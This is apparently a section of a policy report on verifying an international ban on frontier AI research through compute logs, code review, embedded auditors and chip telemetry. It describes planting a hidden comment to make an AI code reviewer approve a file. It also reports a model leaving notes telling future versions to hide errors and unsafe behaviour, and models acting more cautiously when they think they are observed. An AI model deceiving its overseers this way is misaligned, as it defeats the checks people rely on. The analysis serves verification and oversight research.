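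A hidden team that plans to do both its research and its training on small clusters needs only methods that work at that size. If it wants a frontier model, it has to test its methods at close to frontier scale, which means using either monitored chips or a secret data centre.

### How many people could do it

Forbidden research also needs people to think of the experiments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which sets out MIRI's draft, estimates that about 5,000 people work on frontier AI. The estimate starts from the number of contributors that companies named for their models: 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Llama 3, and between 168 and 199 for each of three Chinese models. These add up to 2,708, which the paper rounds up because Anthropic, xAI and some other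 companies don't publish enough detail to count.

They think that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. In 2025, David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the enormous compute budget needed to develop a frontier model.

Luan was talking about people who could run a very expensive project, but inventing one useful method takes less than that. Seven of Barnett's 36 innovations, including AdamW and FlashAttention, came from universities. An inspector who tracked only the staff of the big companies would have missed their inventors. Scher and colleagues put attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000, which may be closer to the number of people who could plausibly contribute. Tens of millions have some basic technical knowledge of AI, but very few could improve on the best methods.

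Governments that want to track 5,000 people, or even 70,000, could manage it, but a covert project needs only a few of them. DeepSeek named 199 authors for V3, a complete model close to the frontier of its time. A project to develop only a better training method could do without most of the people who collect data, run the machines or turn a model into a product. Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might pursue a different approach to AI without anyone noticing.

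### Replacing people with chips

AI systems could shrink this group further. Peng and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, the training code for a small language model and asked it to find improvements. GPT-5.5 proposed a change, a program trained a model with it, and GPT-5.5 used the score to propose another. Five searches ran in parallel for 100 rounds each, on separate slices of 2 to 5 per cent of the training text. The team tried a change on all the text only after it had worked on at least two of the other four slices and then on two larger portions of about 10 per cent.

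Thirteen changes succeeded in full training, and the best raised accuracy by about 2.5 per cent relative to the starting model. The team also had GPT-5.5 test every change on the full text with the same total compute. This allowed only 14 rounds per search and found nothing that met the same standard. Screening ideas on small samples and gradually moving to larger ones found far more improvements with the same compute, and a hidden project could use the same method.

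A complete search took thousands of GPU-hours. A search of 5,000 GPU-hours would take 16 comparable chips about 13 days. People chose the problem, wrote the starting code and set the standard for success, but GPT-5.5 proposed the 500 changes.

The model in this experiment had only 185 million parameters, so the improvements may not help frontier models. The team's attempt to improve reinforcement learning is a reason for caution. It looked promising on the problems the team used for selection, but on 632 new programming problems the best design solved 23.10 per cent, while the unmodified method averaged 23.26 per cent.

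Companies report that AI systems already do much more than this. In September Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1 per cent in February, according to the company's post on the pace of AI development. Humans still supervise the work Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure is weak evidence of how well Claude would do on its own.

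METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, published a more independent check in November. Between August and October, Anthropic let METR interview its staff and see data on its training runs, compute and unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as they had before October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. It credited about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that share. Growth in compute didn't explain the change.

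METR also found that Anthropic's researchers mainly use the models as assistants. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous work could become more important soon.

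The 1.9 figure is also uncertain. The index behind it uses tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the period that METR used for comparison. Anthropic kept most of the evidence that METR considered most useful out of the published report. McCandlish defended this partly by saying that the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. METR acknowledged that readers have to trust its judgement more than usual.

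The findings are mixed on how much research depends on chips. AI assistance sped up Anthropic's progress by more than the growth in its compute could explain, which suggests that a lack of skilled labour had been holding it back. If so, a hidden project with many AI researchers might get more out of a small cluster than past teams did. However, in informal polls some Anthropic staff said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, while the models improved only about twice as fast. The staff may have overestimated their speedup. But if they were even roughly right, something other than labour now limits progress, and waiting for experiments to run is an obvious candidate.

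In 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that existing AI systems did not obviously seem able to do research that would advance superintelligence much. That claim is harder to defend after METR's review, even though people still direct the work. Any ban that governments negotiate now would have to take into account AI systems that can replace at least some of a research team.

A hidden project would need its own copy of a capable model, because a company hosting the model could notice what the project was using it for. Scher writes that automating restricted research would probably require both unmonitored chips and the model's weights (its parameters). He doubts that companies could stop a well-resourced state from stealing the weights. A state that had them could run as many copies of the model as its chips allowed.

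Those copies would compete with the experiments for chips. Scher says that running a model takes relatively few chips, and that smaller models can run on consumer hardware. But the smaller the model, the less likely it is to do good research. On a cluster of 16 H100s, a project might have to choose between generating more ideas and running more tests. The published work gives little idea of how many chips a useful team of these copies would occupy, and that number matters a great deal here.

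### What would settle the question

Barnett suggests extending his study to post-training, including the methods behind DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through problems step by step. He also suggests studying methods for training on scattered chips, which MIRI's draft would restrict. If post-training innovations also needed only a day or two on 16 H100s, it would be hard to argue that chip monitoring could expose the research. If most needed hundreds of chips, the case that inspectors could enforce a research ban would be much stronger.

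Interviews could help estimate the compute used in failed experiments. Barnett proposes asking researchers how much compute they used in total for every unit they reported. Closed laboratories could answer more precisely from their own records. METR's review suggests that an outside group can get access to that kind of information, though the company may not let it publish much.

Researchers could also measure how often small experiments pick the right method. They could take a few dozen language-model techniques, some of which worked at large scale and some of which didn't, and test each one at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP. The smallest scale at which the ranking became reliable would give a rough minimum size for a useful secret project. Meta's results for video ranking are a start, but they may not carry over to frontier language models.

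The most direct test would be to give a small team 16 H100s and a capable AI system, and see whether they could rediscover methods that the laboratories had found but not published. The laboratories would have to judge the results, since only they would know the answers. Those that wanted a slowdown their rivals couldn't evade would have good reason to take part, but the exercise might produce the kind of roadmap that worries McCandlish.

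## Can reviewers spot forbidden methods in training code?

A team that finds a better method on a few hidden chips gains little until it uses the method to train a powerful model. If that takes a large cluster, inspectors who read the code for every job on large clusters could catch the method without finding the team. Scher ranks this code review first among his checks on monitored chips, and MIRI's draft agreement would make it a condition of every medium-sized training run.

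### What inspectors would check before a run

For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer first gives the agreement's technical body all the training code and data, plus an estimate of the total compute. The data may include medical records or trade secrets, so officials read it under supervision, a log records what they open, and they may not take any of it away. If they can't see enough, they can refuse the run.

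American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre then check that the code uses only techniques on the approved-methods list. Either country's inspectors can demand changes or withhold the written approval that the run needs. Engineers often adjust a run during training, for example by lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) if it becomes unstable. The technical body would therefore approve certain small changes in advance, and the developer would report each one it made. Officials could also ask for copies of the partly trained model and halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

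A list of allowed methods is easier to apply than a rule against new ones. The AdamW update rule differs from the older Adam rule mainly in how it applies a term that keeps the parameters small. An inspector whose list includes Adam but not AdamW can see that the formulas differ and stop the run. Without a list, the inspector has to decide whether the change is a significant improvement, and AdamW's inventors had to train models to find that out. The problem gets worse when AI systems write the changes. Of the 500 changes that GPT-5.5 proposed in the Meta team's experiment, only 13 succeeded. An inspector with a list wouldn't need to identify those 13, which nobody could have done by reading the code.

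The list has to cover more than techniques, though. Suppose a covert team discovers that a model trains much better with a particular learning rate for each of its 60 layers. It could enter those rates as 60 numbers in a settings file, and every technique in the code would still be on the list. To catch this, the list would need permitted ranges for settings and rules about which techniques a developer may combine.

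Training data raises a similar problem, because better examples can make a model more capable with no change to the code. Scher thinks forbidden improvements in data may be hard to define in an agreement. He suggests limiting how much AI-generated text a training run may include, which models may write it, or which subjects it may cover.

The list's simplicity would burden legitimate developers. Suppose a group of hospitals wants to train a model on body scans using 5 × 10^22 FLOP, with a new way of handling three-dimensional images. It could use an older method, shrink the model until the run fits below 10^22 FLOP, or apply to have the new method added. The United States and China could each veto the addition, so a harmless technique might wait for years over an unrelated dispute. A company with a good secret method would have to reveal it to get it approved, and a published list would then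 reveal it to everyone.

The draft softens this by letting the technical body's director exempt activities considered safe, such as work on self-driving vehicles or medical technology. An exempt run could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. The hospitals would probably qualify. However, exemptions would be the obvious way to disguise general-purpose research, so inspectors would have to read exempt code especially carefully.

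### When a secret method would surface

If a covert team uses its method in a training run on a monitored cluster, reviewers will find a technique that isn't on the approved list. They can stop the run and ask where the technique came from. Finding it may be the first sign of the research that produced it.

A team could avoid code review by training in a large secret data centre, and even a small hidden cluster might be enough if its method were good. Sixteen H100s can perform about 10^23 FLOP in ten weeks. With a method that cut the compute needed tenfold, the team could train a model about as capable as approved methods could produce at the 10^24 ceiling. This would be a big discovery for one hidden team, since MIRI's estimate of past progress implies that the whole field took about two years to achieve a tenfold saving. MIRI set the ceiling below the level at which it expected models trained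 with 2025 methods to be dangerous, so the team would need an even larger saving, or more compute, to build a dangerous model.

Developers can make an existing model more useful without more training by giving it better instructions, connecting it to tools, or letting it work on a problem for longer. The draft's definition of frontier methods leaves out anything that doesn't change a model's parameters, such as prompting. MIRI does worry about advances in how models run, and its commentary would restrict research on them, but a review of training code wouldn't reveal that research.

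A government could also store up forbidden methods for years, then expel the inspectors and openly use all the methods in one training run. The review couldn't prevent this. Other countries would know that the agreement had broken down, but they might not have long to react.

### Letting an AI system read the code

Large laboratories produce far more code than a few inspectors could read. Scher proposes automated screening, in which an AI system might flag files that contain a new training algorithm without showing inspectors the algorithm.

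The inspectors would have to be sure that the system had reviewed all the code, which Scher lists as an open difficulty. A laboratory could keep a second set of files on another machine, or have researchers write the sensitive parts at home. As a partial remedy, he suggests a signed ledger that would record the organisation's code for later audit. The ledger could store a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter of the file. The laboratory then couldn't quietly replace old code, but it could still leave code out of the ledger.

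A fingerprint also doesn't prove that the chips ran the file it came from. A developer could get one program approved and run another. Inspectors would need either chips that can reliably report which program they are running, or some way of checking the results afterwards. Scher says reliable reporting is difficult because the hardware and software are proprietary.

Trusting the reviewing model may be the hardest part. Scher wants a model that does the job well, is hard to trick and doesn't sabotage the checks. A developer could trick it simply by hiding a comment in the code that tells it to approve the file. With unlimited submissions, a developer could also keep rewriting a forbidden method until the model approved it. Inspectors could counter this by recording every attempt and treating repeated rejections as suspicious.

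The commercial tools Scher cites, such as Claude Code Review and Cursor Bugbot, mostly look for bugs and security holes, and code that uses a forbidden method may have neither. GPT-5.5's success at improving a training program suggests that current models understand such code well, but recognising a disguised method is a different skill.

Sabotage is also a concern. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions telling future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. In August, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce found that models gave more cautious answers, and reasoned longer and more critically, when they thought they were talking to people from AI laboratories, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* The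 effects were small on average, but a reviewing model that behaved this way might do better when inspectors tested it than in its daily work.

A good test of an AI reviewer would use methods that the model hasn't already read about. A current model would recognise AdamW hidden in a codebase because it has seen the method in thousands of documents, so catching it would be weak evidence that the model could recognise a real discovery. The laboratories could supply unpublished methods, disguise some of them, and mix them with harmless changes. The test would then measure how many forbidden methods the reviewer caught and how often it raised a false alarm.

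### False alarms

Suppose 1,000 research groups submit their code and ten of them are cheating. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of cheats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest groups will flag eight of the ten cheats and about 50 of the 990 honest groups. Inspectors will then have about 58 groups to investigate, and two cheats will have passed. Based on the flag alone, the chance that a flagged group is cheating is about one in seven.

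The ratio gets worse as cheating becomes rarer. With one cheat among the 1,000, the reviewer would still flag about 50 honest groups. Repeating the review wouldn't necessarily help. If it ran every month and its mistakes were random, nearly half of the honest groups would get at least one false alarm within a year. In practice, the mistakes would probably fall repeatedly on the same groups, because some honest work looks a lot like forbidden work.

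A second review of the flagged groups would shorten the list. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about nine groups would still be flagged, six of them guilty. But nearly four guilty groups would escape instead of two. Two AI reviewers might make the same mistakes, so people would be a better choice for the second review.

Reducing false alarms would also help, and the approved list is most useful for this. If clear rules cut the false alarm rate from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the first review would flag about 13 groups instead of 58, and eight of the 13 would be guilty. Inspectors could follow up 13 cases properly, but 58 would be more of a strain. If all 58 groups were in one country, the draft's short-notice inspections wouldn't cover them, because each country has to accept only 20 a year. Inspectors would then have to settle most cases by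 asking for records and interviewing staff.

### Proving what the chips ran

Even a perfect reviewer needs to know that the code it read is the code that trained the model. Researchers have worked on this problem under names such as proof of learning and proof of training data. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and that the developer keep enough records to show an inspector how a declared run produced it. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) worked out ways for a developer to prove which data were used to train a model.

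In outline, the developer saves the model's parameters at regular intervals, along with the code and the order of the training data. An inspector picks some of the intervals at random, reruns the training from the saved parameters to the next save, and compares the result with that save. Rerunning declared work is one of the methods inspectors could use under MIRI's draft.

Suppose a developer divides a training run into 1,000 intervals and falsifies the records of 100. An inspector who reruns ten intervals has about a 35 per cent chance of missing every false one. Rerunning 30, which takes 3 per cent of the original compute, lowers that chance to about 4 per cent. A forbidden training method would be easier to catch, because a developer would normally use it throughout the run, so almost any interval the inspector chose would fail to match the approved code.

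A developer could forge the whole record by secretly training a model with the forbidden method, then presenting the result as the starting point of a permitted run. To counter this, Choi and colleagues made the developer commit to a random starting point before training, in a way that the inspector can check. They also used a model's temporary improvement on examples it has just seen. If a saved copy shows no such improvement on the data that the developer claims to have just used, the record is probably false.

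Large runs are also hard to repeat exactly. The order in which chips add numbers affects the rounding, so an honest rerun may end with slightly different parameters. The inspector has to allow for small differences, which a cheat may try to exploit.

In June 2026, Scher thought that Choi and colleagues' methods needed further research before inspectors could use them. Even if the methods worked, they would prove only that a declared run had used particular code and data. Someone would still have to compare that code with the approved list and check chip records to see whether the developer had trained anything else.

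### Checking plans and papers

Scher proposes that researchers register their plans in advance, which would also let inspectors look at research before the code exists. Researchers already do something similar for clinical trials and experiments on people, though Scher thinks automation could make the process much faster. He expects registration mainly to prevent accidental violations. It would also make code review easier, because the reviewer could compare the code with a stated plan instead of guessing what an experiment was for. But predicting where research will lead is hard, and work meant to make a model train more reliably could easily end up making it train faster.

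The authority would also read results before publication. American law has precedents for this. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government stop inventors from publishing patent applications that affect national security, and officials have used it on hundreds of cryptography patents, according to Scher and colleagues. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. Courts have not settled whether that rule is constitutional. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

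Pre-publication review would be a bigger change in AI, because many researchers share their code openly while they are still working on it. They would have to stop doing so in the most sensitive areas. Review would slow the spread of forbidden methods among law-abiding researchers, but a covert team has no reason to submit a paper.

### Auditors inside the laboratory

Much of what inspectors need to know isn't in the code, such as why a team dropped one project and started another, but an auditor who works in the building can ask. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and now has two at each. American meat plants can't slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are present. MIRI's draft would similarly place American and Chinese auditors in former AI laboratories and in organisations whose work is hard to distinguish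 from forbidden research.

AI companies have begun to offer outside evaluators access voluntarily. In September 2026 Amodei promised them "ongoing, employee-like access" at Anthropic, with offices, badges and company laptops, according to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei intended the access partly as a way to check whether a company was really slowing down.

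Anthropic first named Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

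Unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish. It kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it removed only confidential information and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

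On 15 October Anthropic said that a METR team had started work with employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio as an evaluator. OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks.

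OpenAI's evaluators can see some source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. But they can't see the company's internal Slack messages, and Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher OpenAI had recently fired, said Altman overpromised in September and the company was trying to "quietly walk back" his promise. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

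These evaluators mostly look for models that deceive people or undermine their safeguards. A ban would require auditors to examine training methods, which are among companies' most closely guarded secrets. Under the current arrangement, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property. An inspector checking for forbidden methods couldn't accept that exception. Companies that worry about evaluators taking secrets to a competitor would worry much more about inspectors from a rival government.

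Audit teams can also be too small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says METR has six people at Anthropic, too few to audit a frontier laboratory. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. He also warns that auditors who share an office with staff and join them for drinks will find it harder to criticise people who have become friends. Nuclear inspectors face the same risk, but they work for the government, and a plant can't ask them to leave.

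METR's team at Anthropic could still run a useful trial. Anthropic could list the methods it had used by a certain date, and METR could try to establish whether a later training run used any others. Anthropic's engineers, who would know the answer, could then tell METR what it had missed. This would give negotiators a first measurement of how well auditors with good access can detect unlisted methods, though auditing a laboratory that was trying to deceive them would be harder.

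## Can computing logs show that no forbidden experiments were run?

An auditor such as METR could read the code for one training run and still not know what else the company's chips had done that month. To find out, it would need a log of every job. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors can check now or could check soon. But a forbidden experiment might use only a few of many thousands of chips, so checking a ban would require far more exact logs than checking a slowdown.

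### Accounting for every chip-hour

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could publish an account of its compute and have an outsider check it. The proposal was written for pacing schemes, under which companies would move compute from research to customers. It measures compute in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip running for an hour.

The company would log every workload, with the type of chip, the time window and the chip-hours. Dean and Larsen's sample entries range from a training job of 96,000 chip-hours to a customer's use of 0.4 chip-hours. An entry for a research job would also list the owner, the code and the datasets, and link to any AI agent that started the job and any agents the job started. An entry for customer use would list the account, the model, the number of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write)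 and whether the company later trained on the conversation.

The company then converts the hours to one unit, such as H100-equivalents, because newer chips do more work per hour. A research team with 10,000 chips twice as fast as an H100 would count as using 20,000 H100-equivalents. The speed difference between two chips depends partly on the task, so a company could make its research look smaller by choosing a favorable conversion rate. Dean and Larsen propose that the company publish its rates.

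Next, AI systems and people sort the workloads. Anything that helps make models more capable counts as capability work, even if it also helps safety. This covers experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training better models, and using AI inside the company for any of these. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define the category precisely, but think the exact boundary matters little as long as work outside it can't do much for capabilities. AI Futures Project tried to avoid leaving this judgement to regulators.

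The company also estimates how much compute was idle, including spares, machines that were down and new racks not yet in use. In one example, 7 per cent is idle, 64 per cent goes to capability research, 21 per cent to customers, 4 per cent to other research and 4 per cent to classifiers that look for misuse. The company trains on some of the customers' conversations, so 2 of the 21 points also count as capability work, which brings the capability total to 66 per cent.

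It would publish these shares perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, likely error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random with bigger projects more likely to be picked. Dean and Larsen want companies to face penalties for false figures, starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and moving later to financial disclosures or direct regulation. They expect chief executives and boards to check more carefully once they are answerable for the numbers, though executives could still lie and staff could still hide work from them.

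Finally, a third-party auditor verifies the disclosure, for example by picking entries at random and reading the code behind them to check that the company classified them correctly.

### What a 6 per cent error could hide

Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to evade it. A company might use chips that never appear in its log, or record capability work as something else. They argue that further auditing measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent, even against a company trying hard to cheat. This is an estimate, and a trial inside a real company might give a different figure.

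An error of 6 points would be tolerable for the slowdown they use as an illustration, in which capability work falls from 66 to 20 per cent of compute. It would be a bigger problem for AI Futures Project's scheme, which could leave a company only 5 per cent for improving its models, because a company that doubled that share to 10 per cent might still be within the margin of error.

The mismatch is much greater for a research ban. In a fleet of 100,000 H100-equivalents, 6 per cent is 6,000 chips, which is 750 times the eight chips that would have been enough for about half of the innovations in Barnett's study.

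| Use of a 100,000-chip fleet | Chips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Capability work without pacing, in Dean and Larsen's example | 66,000 | 66% |
| Capability work with pacing, in the same example | 20,000 | 20% |
| Error that they think auditors could achieve | 6,000 | 6% |
| Research allowance under AI Futures Project's scheme | 5,000 | 5% |
| Largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored | 16 | 0.016% |
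| Enough for about half of Barnett's innovations | 8 | 0.008% |

6,000 H100s running at half speed for two weeks could repeat the experiments behind about 30 innovations of the size typical of 2024. The 6 per cent error may apply only to the compute reported as capability work. If that compute were 20 per cent of the fleet, the error would shrink to 1,200 chips, which is still 150 times too many.

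Logs might be more useful under a ban than this arithmetic suggests. A company that had stopped frontier research would mostly be running existing models for customers. If its remaining research used 500 chips, auditors could read every research entry instead of estimating a total, and they could find an eight-chip experiment fairly easily. They would still have trouble finding an experiment that the company had recorded as customer service or left out of the log.

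The 30 published project descriptions wouldn't help much either, partly because the company would write them itself. If other research uses 4 per cent of a 100,000-chip fleet, an eight-chip experiment hidden in it would take up 1/500 of that research's chips and have about a 6 per cent chance of appearing among the 30 descriptions in any fortnight. An experiment that ran all year would have a nearly 80 per cent chance of appearing at least once, but eight H100s at half speed could finish the experiments behind Barnett's median innovation in about eight days.

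AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors could audit the largest computing jobs first for capability research. The proposal is meant to stop AI systems from autonomously designing their successors, work that would probably appear as very large jobs. Inspectors would check small experiments last.

Auditors also need to know how many chips a developer actually uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how outsiders can estimate compute use at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. It distinguishes the chips a developer uses from those it owns, because some developers mostly rent. An auditor could compare a company's log with its purchases and its cloud providers' bills. This might reveal that a data centre was missing from the log, but eight missing chips would look like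 a clerical error.

### What a chip's power use gives away

Inspectors may be able to check the log against a chip's physical behaviour, which depends on what the chip is doing. To run a finished model (inference), a chip puts the input through the model in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text.

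In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman (of MIRI) and Tajdari (2026) tested whether a program could recognise training from signals like these. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature, memory use and the flow of data in and out. They collected 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, totalling about 117 chip-hours. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as cryptocurrency mining, rendering and scientific simulation. They used the runs to build a random forest, a classifier in which 400 decision trees vote on whether a chip is training.

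Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new ways to disguise training and then retrained the classifier to catch them, producing 20 families of disguise. To test the classifier on unfamiliar disguises, they left out one family at a time, trained the classifier on the rest and tested it on the missing one.

The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time overall. Its accuracy on unfamiliar disguises averaged 95.2 per cent, excluding those from attackers who could study the classifier. It caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training that was spread over several chips. Even after retraining, it caught only 43 to 87 per cent of unfamiliar disguises from attackers who knew how it worked.

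This is good evidence that inspectors could detect a large training run in a monitored data centre. Rahman and Tajdari call single-chip training much less important than training on many chips, which makes sense if the aim is to catch frontier models. But small runs matter most for a research ban, and those were easier to hide.

They also argue that disguise is impractical at frontier scale, because a cheat can move the extra energy use around or do less training but can't eliminate it. A disguise that wasted nine-tenths of the chips' time would ruin a frontier run, but a company with 100,000 chips could easily spare enough to disguise an experiment that needed eight.

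False alarms would also burden inspectors. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of work that wasn't training, so one check of 100,000 chips all doing permitted work would produce about 3,000 false alarms. Inspectors could reduce that number by watching each chip for longer or by requiring stronger evidence before flagging one, but requiring stronger evidence would let more real training go undetected.

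All these results assume that the readings are genuine, but a company that controls the machines could send false ones. Rahman and Tajdari say that inspectors would need counters that the owner can't tamper with, signed transmissions, and monitoring software that the owner can't replace. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes timing and memory measurements that could indicate whether a chip was busy even if inspectors trusted neither the chip nor the computer it sat in.

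A September follow-up, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), used a probe to record 1,610 traces of physical signals from 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. In 680 of the traces, the researchers had disguised what the chip was doing. They note that small training updates are harder to recognise when mixed into long stretches of inference, though the mixing slows the training.

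Even with a perfect detector, an inspector would learn only that a chip was training a model. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier has no access to code, data or parameters, which protects trade secrets but also prevents it from recognising a forbidden method. Swapping the Adam update rule for AdamW, for instance, hardly changes the arithmetic, so the power readings should look almost the same. MIRI's draft would also let anyone train below 10^22 FLOP without permission, so a small training run wouldn't be evidence of a violation.

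Some restricted research would hardly register as training. Nine of Barnett's 36 innovations took almost no compute. An AI system that proposes new methods is doing inference. A model attempting tasks during reinforcement learning is also doing inference, until the training program uses the results to adjust the model.

Cloud providers face a related problem when a developer splits up a large job to stay below a reporting threshold. Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that providers could probably detect this. Researchers wouldn't need to split up their work, because research already consists of many small jobs, each of which may be legal on its own.

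Governments could avoid some of this monitoring by changing the chips. In October more than two dozen researchers proposed that manufacturers stop making chips that can train frontier models, perhaps for ten years, and make inference-only chips instead. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-authored the proposal, explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that these chips would restrict operations that training requires. Manufacturers could also set them up to run only approved models. The new chips would be of little use to a covert team testing training methods, but the team could use older chips, and a few of those would be enough for many experiments.

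### Reading the requests that AI systems receive

When AI systems do research, much of the work passes through them as text. A classifier could scan that text and flag exchanges that look like restricted research. For example, anyone reading GPT-5.5's exchanges in the Meta team's experiment would have known that it was trying to improve a training program.

Inspectors would learn more about purpose from this than from a power reading. Dean and Larsen's log links each research job to the agent that started it, so an inspector who found a suspicious training job could trace it back to the agent and, if the company had kept the transcript, read the instructions. AI companies already use classifiers to look for misuse, so they wouldn't have to start from scratch. The hard part would be training a classifier to distinguish forbidden research from permitted research, especially if officials kept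 changing the definition.

Many customers would object to anyone reading their requests. Some have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the AI company doesn't keep the text. Dean and Larsen would log transcripts only for customers without such an agreement. For the rest, an auditor would know the model and the number of tokens but not what the customer had asked for. A classifier could label the text without storing it, but then the auditor couldn't check whether the label was right. International inspection would make the privacy problem worse, because American and Chinese officials would each be asking to see what the other country's companies and citizens type.

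Honest requests can also look suspicious, such as a student asking for help comparing two update rules for an exercise. If a company handles 100 million conversations a day and its classifier wrongly flags one in 10,000, inspectors would get 10,000 false alarms daily. They could concentrate on accounts with repeated flags or large computing jobs, but a researcher careful to hide forbidden work would have neither.

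The biggest gap is that a company can read only the requests sent to models it hosts. A project that ran an open model, or a stolen frontier model, on its own chips would escape this monitoring. Reading requests could still stop people from using the best commercial systems for forbidden research, which would slow that research.

### Checking records without trusting the owner

Rival governments would need checks that work even if the company, or the state behind it, is lying. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check each declared job and also confirm that the declared jobs account for everything the chips did.

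Power meters could help inspectors check for undeclared computing. Inspectors would estimate how much computing a data centre had done from its electricity use and compare the result with the declared jobs. This could expose thousands of busy chips that the owner had called idle, but it couldn't expose eight H100s among 100,000, because the eight draw less than 6 kilowatts together and the full set draws about 70 megawatts.

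Network taps could provide much finer evidence. A tap is a device on a cable that copies the data passing through it. In outline, a system of taps could work like this:

1. The owner arranges the chips in groups, so that all data entering or leaving a group passes a tap.
2. The tap calculates a cryptographic fingerprint of the data and sends only the fingerprint to the inspectors. The owner keeps the data.
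3. Later, the inspectors choose some fingerprints at random and ask for the records behind them, which have to match.
4. A sealed computer at the data centre repeats the declared calculation and compares the output with the record. Only the result of the comparison leaves the building.

The owner would have to keep detailed records but show them only on request, so inspectors would see very little of a company's work. Inspectors could also recheck old records as their software improved, so a cheat would have to worry about what they might detect in five years as well as today.

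Random checks can detect much smaller experiments than an estimate of total computing use can. Suppose eight chips in a fleet of 100,000 are running a secret experiment while the owner records them as serving customers. The records are then false for one in every 12,500 minutes of chip time. If every check of a falsely recorded minute exposed it, 37,500 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Repeating 37,500 minutes of work would occupy 26 chips for a day, or about three chips if the inspectors spread the checks over the eight days that the experiment might last. In practice they would need more chips, because large models run on many chips at once and the inspectors would have to repeat the whole calculation.

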